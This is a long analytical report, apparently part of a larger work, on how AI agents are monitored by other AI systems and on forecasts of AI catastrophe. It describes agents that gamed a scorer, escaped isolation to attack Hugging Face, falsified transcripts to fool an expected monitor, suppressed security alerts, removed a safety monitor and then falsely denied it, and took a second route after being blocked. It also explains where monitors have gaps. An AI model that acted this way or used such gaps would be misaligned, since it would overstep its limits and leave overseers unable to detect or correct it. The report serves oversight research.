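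Monitoring can also cover less than it was designed to. The same commentary lists, among the failures Anthropic disclosed, a case in which unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another lapse, which lasted eleven months. That lapse involved people's conversations with a model rather than the conduct of agents, but it shows that a safeguard can stay off for a long time even at a company that takes monitoring seriously.

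### What a half-hour delay allows

An agent that acts every ten seconds will take another 180 actions in half an hour. Carlucci and colleagues point out that engineers may add the agent's code to the company's software before the monitor's verdict arrives. The engineers then have to decide without the verdict, based on the code, the agent's explanation, a colleague's endorsement and fixed rules. If they read the explanation first, they may check whether the code fits it instead of judging the code for themselves.

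Staff can add a further delay if they recognise that they should stop an agent but spend too long getting approval. Carlucci and colleagues found that published safety frameworks name someone who can expand a model's use before a full audit, but nobody who can reduce it. Companies may have given someone the power to reduce use without saying so.

Whether a half-hour delay matters depends on how fast the harm develops. It would be short compared with an attack that takes several days, but some software failures are much faster. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Knight Capital, a trading firm that installed faulty code in 2012. Within 45 minutes the code had sent more than four million orders to the market, and the firm lost over $460 million. A monitor with a half-hour delay would have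 raised the alarm after two thirds of that time had passed.

Checking each action before it takes effect removes the delay. After its models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic built a classifier that checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access in its internal test environments. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

This approach can miss a series of actions that each look harmless but together cause harm. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that current monitors are especially likely to miss slow, persistent attempts, coordination between agents, agents that edit their own logs, and permitted tools used for an unintended purpose. A company therefore has reason to keep the slower review as well, since it covers a longer stretch of the agent's work.

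### Why nobody knows the catch rate

The monitor's judgement is only one of the things that determine how many dangerous acts a company stops. The Indian Express summarises an analysis by METR of a monitor that reviews each action and refers suspicious ones to a person. METR found that a dangerous act could fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, evade detection, or reach a person who wrongly clears it. Someone also has to act on the warning. Putting these together gives

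share stopped = share read × share flagged × share people confirm × share acted on in time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor reads 90% of dangerous acts and flags 80% of the ones it reads, people confirm 90% of those flags, and the company acts in time on 90% of the confirmed cases. The company would stop only 58% of dangerous acts, although every stage looks fairly reliable. If the monitor read 25% of dangerous acts, the company would stop 16%.

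OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that testers construct to contain harmful actions, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* from GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Neither company appears to have published a catch rate for its whole system, of which the monitor is one part. Such a rate would cover only the attacks that testers had thought of, and real misconduct might look quite different.

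Anthropic has disclosed some limits of its tests. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company amended it to clarify that adversarial testing had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. Carlucci and colleagues also quote Anthropic's admission that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations would catch a misaligned model.

False-alarm rates are also missing, and the number of alerts is a poor substitute. A thousand alerts in five months might mean that OpenAI's agents mostly behave well, that its filter is good at removing false alarms, or that its monitor misses a lot of misbehavior.

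At Anthropic, people who read only the 50 or so transcripts that the filter passes on each week can't see what it wrongly discarded. They could read a random sample of the discarded transcripts, but even if they read 300 and all were harmless, 1% of the discards could still be serious.

The best public evidence on human review comes from Anthropic's checks on the practice tasks it uses to train its models. Automated monitors flag tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and a person decides what to do about each flag. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. By spring 2026 the company was producing tasks faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged over 10% of the tasks in use. Reviewing tasks for flaws differs from reviewing agents for misbehavior, but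 tired reviewers could wrongly dismiss correct flags in either job.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They tried to fool the program that scored the test, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

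OpenAI received warnings before the Hugging Face breach. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, one of its teams noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board, but the evaluation continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. In the formula above, at least two warnings got through the earlier stages and failed at the last one, a problem that more capable monitors would not have solved.

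At the time of the attack, OpenAI had deliberately turned off some of its usual guardrails to measure what the models could do. It claims in its technical report that its production guardrails would have recognised the activity as unsafe, and that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

This is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI was judging records from agents that were not working under that monitor. METR did not examine how well the safeguards worked, and did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

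The agents wrongly believed that a model would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, so they researched ways of falsifying those transcripts. Agents had successfully falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. All the examples it found were small experiments and easy to spot. Still, the agents tried to deceive a monitor they expected, so a monitor that works on unsuspecting agents may do less well once they know about it.

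Arora told The Indian Express that no agent looked suspicious individually and that the danger was visible only in the group. METR's evidence does not fully support this, because some agents joined the attack after recognising in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. A monitor that read each agent's reasoning separately might have flagged them, although it would have had more trouble seeing the scale of the joint effort.

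OpenAI has since promised alerts that reach its staff within 30 minutes of a severe incident, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't respond quickly enough. This addresses the failure in June more directly than better detection would. It will work only if staff are willing to stop valuable research because of an alarm that may be false.

The attack did not come close to catastrophe as defined in the first section, because people regained control. It is better evidence about exposure than about how much damage such agents could do. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and expects many other companies' models to reach comparable abilities soon. One of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, agreed that it was a major warning and thought it might be the last, though that is a judgement about future systems that can't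 be settled by this incident alone.

### An investigation by a model that took part

The investigation also tested AI oversight. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol agents, often directing other Sol agents, wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

Their work was unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's software, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. Sol's account did not make the deception clear. When the researchers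 asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it replied that the first agent might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change.

This is a small but direct example of correlated failure. The second overseer recommended more leniency instead of correcting the first one's. An analyst from another developer might have done better, though the exam results in the previous section suggest the improvement could be modest.

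GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. It made up about 5% of the agents involved, and nearly all the rest were copies of an internal research model. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but was not confident it would have detected any. Reading so many accounts of agents cooperating against the rules might also have made Sol more inclined to do the same.

METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. But there was so much material and so little time that the realistic alternative to using AI was a much shallower investigation. Compared with that, the AI overseers were clearly useful, partly because the researchers knew they were unreliable and checked what they could. A company that treated the thousand pages as fact would have been worse off.

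### Misconduct that monitors missed at the time

Counting only the cases that monitors catch makes monitoring look better than it is, though later searches can find some of the cases they missed. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring had largely overlooked such tests, especially those run by outside partners. It had watched some high-risk tests in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

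OpenAI is conducting a much larger search, using AI to help examine 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The Indian Express reports that since 23 September the company has disclosed unauthorised access by its agents to Australian and US government websites, among others, and has told over 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity. In one case, an agent compiling public data on medical spending was refused access to Australia's Medicare website by one route and tried another.

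This search could produce the first substantial count of real misses. For that, OpenAI would need to publish how many of the acts it finds had already triggered an alert, how many a monitor had read and passed (errors of judgement), and how many no monitor had read (gaps in coverage). The count could still be incomplete, because the models doing the search may overlook the same acts as the original monitors.

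The companies' responses also bear on the earlier question of whether catching misconduct reduces later exposure. After discovering misconduct, Anthropic paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills and stopped some of its higher-risk training for several weeks, which reduced exposure for a time. OpenAI's response to the alert in June did not reduce exposure. A realistic model of oversight would therefore assume that companies learn from warnings only some of the time.

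### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports two cases from October 2026, neither of which OpenAI placed in its most severe category. On 3 October, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent working on an internal test suppressed automatic security alerts. It had earlier been told not to send messages on Slack, the company's chat service, and decided that this also covered safety notifications. On 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor while copying code, and later wrongly denied doing so.

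OpenAI gave a fairly innocent explanation, that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them". People also misread instructions, and an instruction not to send messages is ambiguous. The false denial might have been another mistake.

But OpenAI also said that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. It is testing whether its models tend to avoid being monitored and look for reasons to justify doing so. One test would be to give agents equally vague instructions about a safety monitor and about an ordinary component, such as a billing notice. Carelessness would be the likely cause if they removed both equally often, but removing the monitor more often would be evidence that they tend to avoid being monitored.

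The danger is similar whether an agent disables a monitor by mistake or on purpose, because either way the company is less able to detect the next dangerous act. If several overseers depend on the same stream of alerts, they all fail together, so disabling the monitor is a common cause of failure in the sense of the beta-factor model. The motive affects how often this would happen and whether the agent would choose the worst moment.

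A company needs a separate way to detect that a monitor is missing, such as an alarm that sounds when expected messages stop arriving. It could also deny agents permission to change monitoring code, which requires no AI judgement. OpenAI says it is making its monitoring harder for models to disable.

### How long written reasoning will remain useful

Much of what investigators know about these cases comes from the agents' written reasoning. Inc. Russia quotes Zack Korman, who runs the monitoring company Embroidery, as saying that such reasoning is the most reliable sign of trouble. He compared it to a malicious program that announces it is malicious. OpenAI is putting significantly more computing power into monitoring agents' reasoning.

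The October case with GPT-6 Astra is slightly reassuring about that model. OpenAI knew that the agent had considered whether to keep the monitor, presumably because the question appeared in its reasoning. But a single case can't show how often Astra's reasoning omits something important, and OpenAI is less likely to learn of the cases where it does.

Developers can also damage this evidence by accident if they train a model on what it writes in its reasoning and so teach it to hide its thinking. Anthropic tries hard to avoid such training but found that misconfigured software had caused it in a fraction of its runs, and has since added technical protections. When Anthropic introduced real-time monitoring into training, it modified the monitor to avoid rewarding the model for evading it.

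If models' reasoning became uninformative, every monitor that relied on it would get worse at once, whichever company built it. One alternative is to read a model's internal activity directly. Inc. Russia reports that Goodfire sells a tool that does this with small classifiers, and that internal signals are harder to fake than outward behaviour. There is not yet comparable evidence of how well this works on deployed agents.

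### Overseers that depend on the agents' own code

The cases so far involve agents that got past a safeguard or removed one. Agents could also weaken oversight gradually, because they write some of the software it depends on. Barrett and colleagues raised a related concern in April 2026 after reviewing a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Google DeepMind reasoned that the model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled people and a basic awareness of its own situation. It had tested for both abilities and concluded that the model did not have both.

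The reviewers replied that a model might do damage indirectly by weakening the company's safety systems, either on purpose or because staff relied on AI too much. A more capable successor could later exploit the weakness. Testing each model separately would miss this. The first model might pass because it could do little harm by itself, and the second might pass a test that assumed the company's defences were still intact.

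Carlucci and colleagues describe how this could happen through ordinary work. Agents write code, tests and documentation, which later agents and reviewers treat as examples of what is normal. Suppose the coding company's agent habitually writes tests that ignore outgoing network connections. After a year, most of the company's tests might have the same gap. A second model that judged new changes by those tests would approve a change that sent passwords to an outside server. Switching to a model from another developer would not help if it relied on the same tests.

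They also expect safeguards to weaken together. The same internal policies set an agent's permissions, the amount of human review and the threshold for alerts. Staff who are busy and see mostly false alerts have reasons to relax all three. Each decision may be sensible, but together they could let one dangerous act get past every safeguard. A gap can open more suddenly if the company starts using a new model before adjusting monitors tuned for the old one.

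Barrett and colleagues also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, though nobody had tried to hide anything. This is a good objection to the safety case as written, but it is less relevant to catastrophe, because the reviewers counted a loss of $1 billion as severe harm and people recovered from the CrowdStrike failure. A system that people could no longer control would probably have to survive their attempts to stop it, so stealth would matter more.

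Neither paper shows that this kind of decay is happening. Both teams worked from public documents and looked for ways oversight might fail. The papers share two authors, Fillingham and James Walpole, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between independent teams would. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to make a deployment decision.

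Companies already have much of the data that would answer the question. Carlucci and colleagues want them to track how long it takes to act on an alert, how much agent-written code each reviewer has to handle, and how many exceptions to the access rules have accumulated. They suggest publishing summaries and giving the full figures to an auditor in confidence, since details of the gaps could help an attacker.

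## Forecasts of AI catastrophe and what they assume about oversight

The incidents and tests described so far involved harm that people recovered from. The only numbers for catastrophe are forecasts, and several groups made careful ones between 2021 and 2023. A low forecast is not good evidence that AI oversight will work. A forecaster who expects AI to check AI has presumably allowed for it, but an overall forecast doesn't show whether the forecaster thinks oversight lowers the risk or raises it.

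### What one number leaves out

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given that another is true. If F is a serious failure of AI and O is widespread AI oversight, then P(F | O) is the chance of failure given that AI oversight is widespread. The *law of total probability* connects it to the overall forecast:

P(F) = P(F | O) × P(O) + P(F | not O) × P(not O)

In a hypothetical example, two forecasters both estimate a 25% chance of serious failure and an 80% chance of widespread AI oversight.

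| | Chance of failure with widespread AI oversight | Chance of failure without it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 20% | 45% | 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 45% = 25% |
| Forecaster B | 28% | 13% | 0.8 × 28% + 0.2 × 13% = 25% |

A thinks failure is less than half as likely with AI oversight as without it, while B thinks it is more than twice as likely. Someone who knew only the 25% and 80% figures could not tell A's view from B's.

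Those two figures imply that the chance of failure with AI oversight is between about 6% and 31%, because anything outside that range would require the chance without it to be below zero or above 100%. The chance of failure without AI oversight could be anywhere from zero to 100%. The forecast is mainly about the future the forecaster expects, and it gives very little information about the alternative.

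### Learning that oversight is widespread, and making it so

Even Forecaster A might not think that AI oversight makes anyone safer. Companies may be more willing to rely on AI overseers if earlier AI systems behaved well, so widespread AI oversight may partly be a sign that AI was fairly safe anyway. The next table shows how A could have reached those numbers by imagining 100 equally likely futures.

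| | With widespread AI oversight | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Early systems behaved well | 60 futures, 3 failures (5%) | 5 futures, no failures (0%) |
| Early systems behaved badly | 20 futures, 13 failures (65%) | 15 futures, 9 failures (60%) |
| All futures | 80 futures, 16 failures (20%) | 20 futures, 9 failures (45%) |

Failure is five percentage points more likely with AI oversight, whether early systems behaved well or badly, perhaps because companies that trust their overseers run more agents and so increase exposure. Across all futures combined, however, failure is less likely with oversight, because early systems behaved badly in only a quarter of the futures with it, compared with three quarters of those without it.

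To work out what a decision about oversight would do, A has to keep the mix of futures fixed at 65 good starts and 35 bad ones:

risk if someone makes AI oversight widespread = 0.65 × 5% + 0.35 × 65% = 26%

risk if someone prevents it = 0.65 × 0% + 0.35 × 60% = 21%

By A's reasoning, requiring AI oversight everywhere would raise the risk from 25% to 26%, but a government that saw A's 20% and 45% might require it in the expectation that the risk would fall to 20%. The calculation of 26% assumes that the behaviour of early systems is the only thing that affects both the use of overseers and the chance of failure.

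The error can also make oversight look less helpful than it is. Companies add overseers after things go wrong, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so widespread oversight might be a sign of trouble. Forecaster B could then give a higher risk with oversight than without it and still believe that overseers help. Differences in how capable AI becomes probably distort the comparison too. If AI stays too weak to cause a catastrophe, companies will have less need for AI overseers, so some of the futures without them will be safe because AI is weak.

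### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI gives an overall probability of catastrophe and breaks the route to it into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The premises concern AI systems with advanced abilities that can make plans and understand their strategic situation. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

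| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 | Carlsmith, multiplied so far | Superforecasters, multiplied so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
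| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to twice Carlsmith's, but their product for all the premises is about 25 times lower, mostly because of the fourth and fifth, on high-impact failure and disempowerment. With Carlsmith's figures for those two and their own for the rest, their product would have been 4.3%. The last premise accounts for a further factor of about 2.4, but Carlsmith regards it as largely a question of ethics and is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it.

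Oversight of deployed systems would matter most for the fourth and fifth premises. A monitor might stop a system before it did a trillion dollars of damage, or help people regain control afterwards. Access controls, armies, laws or ordinary human caution might do the same, so a forecaster could put disempowerment at 5% without expecting any help from AI overseers. Oversight during training would instead affect the third premise, on which the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith.

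Reviewers of the original report answered the same questions, so their figures give some idea of how much the argument that AI can check AI lowers estimates of risk. Aschenbrenner strongly believed that competing AI systems would keep a misaligned one in check, but he still put the chance of disempowerment, the step where this would matter most, at 20%, half of Carlsmith's figure. His overall estimate was about 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's. The rest of the difference came from his doubts that such systems would arrive by 2070 and that losing power to them would be so bad. Another reviewer, Levinstein, wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI, yet gave an overall risk of 12%.

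### Whether multiplying premises makes the risk look too small

When Good Judgment asked the superforecasters for the overall probability directly, their median was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Part of this gap may arise because the product of medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' own products. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 90% and 10%, another gives them 10% and 90%, and a third gives both 50%. The median for each premise is 50%, so the product of the medians is 25%. The forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 25%, so the median of those products is 9%.

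A more serious objection is that breaking a risk into many steps biases the estimate downwards, which critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give extreme probabilities, and this caution compounds across the steps. If six premises should each get 90%, their product is 53%, but a forecaster who gives each one 80% gets 26%. People may also forget to judge each premise as if all the earlier ones were true.

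Forgetting this matters particularly for oversight, because the fifth premise applies only if safeguards have already failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI overseers are equally likely to turn out good or poor. With good overseers, the chance of high-impact failure is 5%, and the chance that such a failure leads to disempowerment is also 5%. With poor ones, both are 45%. A forecaster who averages each step separately gets 25% twice and a product of about 6%. The right answer is about 10%:

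0.5 × 5% × 5% + 0.5 × 45% × 45% ≈ 10%

A high-impact failure is evidence that the overseers are poor, so the chance that disempowerment follows such a failure is 41%. The forecaster who used 25% treated two failures of the same overseers as independent. A company makes a similar mistake when it multiplies the miss rates of two similar monitors.

In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, objects that Carlsmith asks how people might avoid a catastrophe, when he could ask how they might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Reaching that state would require several things to go right. If survival required five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance of catastrophe would be 67%. But multiplying steps is no more reliable here, because the same caution about extreme probabilities would now make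 the risk look too large. Neither list is obviously the right one, since a catastrophe might happen without one of Carlsmith's premises, and people might survive even if one of Lifland's steps went wrong.

The superforecasters' results don't show a consistent bias. In September 2022, before they discussed the premises as a group, their median probabilities for the premises multiplied to about 0.9%, while their median overall forecast was 0.3%. By May 2023 the product had fallen to 0.2% and the overall forecast had risen to 1%, although some forecasters had joined in the meantime. A few individuals' overall forecasts were far from the product of their own premise probabilities. One superforecaster with AI expertise gave probabilities that multiply to about 0.4% but put the overall risk at 15%. The premises are useful for locating disagreements, but these mismatches are a good reason not to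 rely heavily on the exact totals.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest of these exercises was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar's summary of its results on AI, the 169 participants worked in teams, tried to persuade one another and wrote down their reasons. The table gives the medians for the superforecasters and the AI experts.

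| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probability estimates for 2100 are about six times the superforecasters' for mass death and eight times for extinction. The estimates vary nearly as much by outcome as by forecaster, since each group thought mass death at least four times as likely as extinction. Neither outcome would include a future in which people lost control of AI but most of them survived.

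Nobody can yet check these forecasts against events, so for dates after 2030 the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. Those who predicted others' answers best tended to give lower estimates of risk. This may mean better forecasters worry less, but superforecasters had an advantage because they were a small group who already knew how their peers thought. Some participants complained about careless answers, including forecasts that gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

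The tournament had no conditional questions about extinction from AI, but a survey afterwards did. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, had arrived by 2070.

| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier forecast, same people | 0.225% | 2% |
| Assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

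The two rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the later survey asked about human extinction without specifying AI as the cause. Still, both groups clearly thought that the arrival of powerful AI would raise the risk. A survey that asked about a world with widespread AI oversight would probably show a similar rise, because respondents would assume that world had powerful AI. To measure their opinion of oversight, the survey would have to ask about the risk with and without oversight at the same level of AI ability.

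### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out why the groups disagreed. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31, including regular video calls with someone from the other side.

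The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year. The gap remained large for a less extreme outcome, AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, for which the medians were 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the concerned group.

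Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone is unlikely to explain their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two sides differed over how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Oversight is relevant to society's response and perhaps to how often AI develops dangerous goals. The two sides' forecasts were much closer for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

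The final medians also limit how much difference each side can expect oversight to make. If both groups expected an 80% chance of widespread AI oversight (an invented figure), the median sceptic's risk estimate could be at most 0.15% with it and 0.6% without it. The median concerned participant's could be at most 25% with it, but as high as 100% without it. Sceptics can therefore disagree about whether AI oversight helps while expecting it to matter little, but the concerned group could expect it to make an enormous difference.

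Some forecasts may not account for safeguards at all. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited government and public responses to AI. One of them, who went from 21% to 18%, admitted largely leaving regulation out of the original estimate. If careful forecasters can omit regulation, some have probably omitted AI oversight too, especially since they made their forecasts before companies had thousands of agents working under AI monitors, and those forecasts would not reflect any view on whether such oversight affects the risk.

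### Questions about what forecasters would learn

The collaboration looked for what it called cruxes, meaning events, usually before 2030, that would change people's minds about the risk. Participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated the chance of the event and then the chance of existential catastrophe if it happened.

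One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, so even a single event that both sides considered important would resolve little of their disagreement.

These questions measure how much people would change their forecasts after learning that an event had happened, which may be quite different from how much the event would change the risk. For both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because such a change would suggest that surprising new evidence had appeared. Persuading forecasters to lower their estimates would not itself prevent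 a catastrophe. A question about AI oversight in the same form would have the same problem, because forecasters might treat widespread oversight mainly as evidence of how AI had developed.

### What forecasters wrote about AI checking AI

The tournament's written rationales contain at least one clear appeal to AI oversight. Hadshar quotes a team whose more optimistic members thought people could control AGI or live alongside it. They suggested giving each system a narrow function, building in fail-safes, or having an AGI "controlled by other AGIs as checks on its actions". This is close to Karnofsky's proposal, but the quoted passage gives no reason to trust the checking systems and no estimate of how much they would lower the risk.

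Another team thought that having several AGI systems might itself be dangerous, because they could fight over the future and wipe people out as a side effect. This is a problem for the idea that misaligned systems would keep one another in check, since their rivalry might stop any one of them from winning but still kill everyone.

Other rationales relied on human oversight. One team expected that "A human will always be kept in the loop to safeguard runaway AI." This is now doubtful for ordinary work, since people at Anthropic read only a tiny fraction of what its agents do. Forecasters may have meant only decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, where human control is more likely to last. A low forecast that assumed people would check most of what AI does would need revising, but the right revision depends on how well AI overseers can replace them.

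One team also expected people to hand over responsibility to AI for the sake of efficiency and convenience, until it was making decisions about systems that people need to survive. None of the quoted arguments addresses whether people would hand over more because another AI was overseeing the first.

### A question that would reveal the sign

None of the published medians from the tournament, its follow-up survey or the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's premises compares the risk with and without widespread AI oversight. The collaboration came closest because its conditional format would suit the question, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, mentions no such comparison in its summary of the results. The concerned group's strongest cruxes tended to be about AI alignment and alignment research, which could overlap with oversight.

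A survey that tried to settle the matter could begin with shared definitions. Respondents would assume that by 2040 AI outperforms people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. AI oversight would count as widespread if AI systems checked at least 90% of agents' actions at the ten largest AI developers. A catastrophe would mean that AI systems beyond human control killed more than 10% of people within five years. The survey would then ask:

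1. How likely is it that AI oversight will be widespread in 2040?
2. How likely is a catastrophe by 2100 if it is widespread, and how likely if it is not?
3. Suppose a coin toss in 2030 decides whether all developers must use AI overseers or may use only human ones. How likely is a catastrophe by 2100 in each case, if developers can still choose how many agents to run and what powers to give them?
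4. How would the answers to question 3 change if developers had to run the same agents, with the same powers, whichever way the coin landed?

The second question measures what respondents would infer from learning that oversight was widespread. The third measures what they think oversight would cause, because a coin toss can't depend on how well earlier systems behaved. The fourth removes the effect of extra deployment. Someone who thought that AI overseers catch more than people do, but that companies would respond by taking far greater risks, would answer that AI oversight lowers the risk in the fourth question and raises it in the third. Two people who disagreed only on the third question would know that their disagreement was about how companies behave.

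Each respondent's answers to the first two questions should also combine to match their overall forecast under the same assumption about AI ability. A mismatch would show that the respondent had not thought about oversight when they gave that forecast.

The main weakness of such a survey is that nobody could score most of the answers, because AI oversight will either be widespread in 2040 or not, and which of these happens won't be decided at random. Rewarding people for predicting one another's answers, as the tournament did, would encourage careful thought but might also reward conformity. A large company could test part of question 3 directly by giving AI monitors to randomly chosen teams and recording how many more agents those teams ran than other teams, what powers they gave the agents, and how many staged dangerous acts got through.
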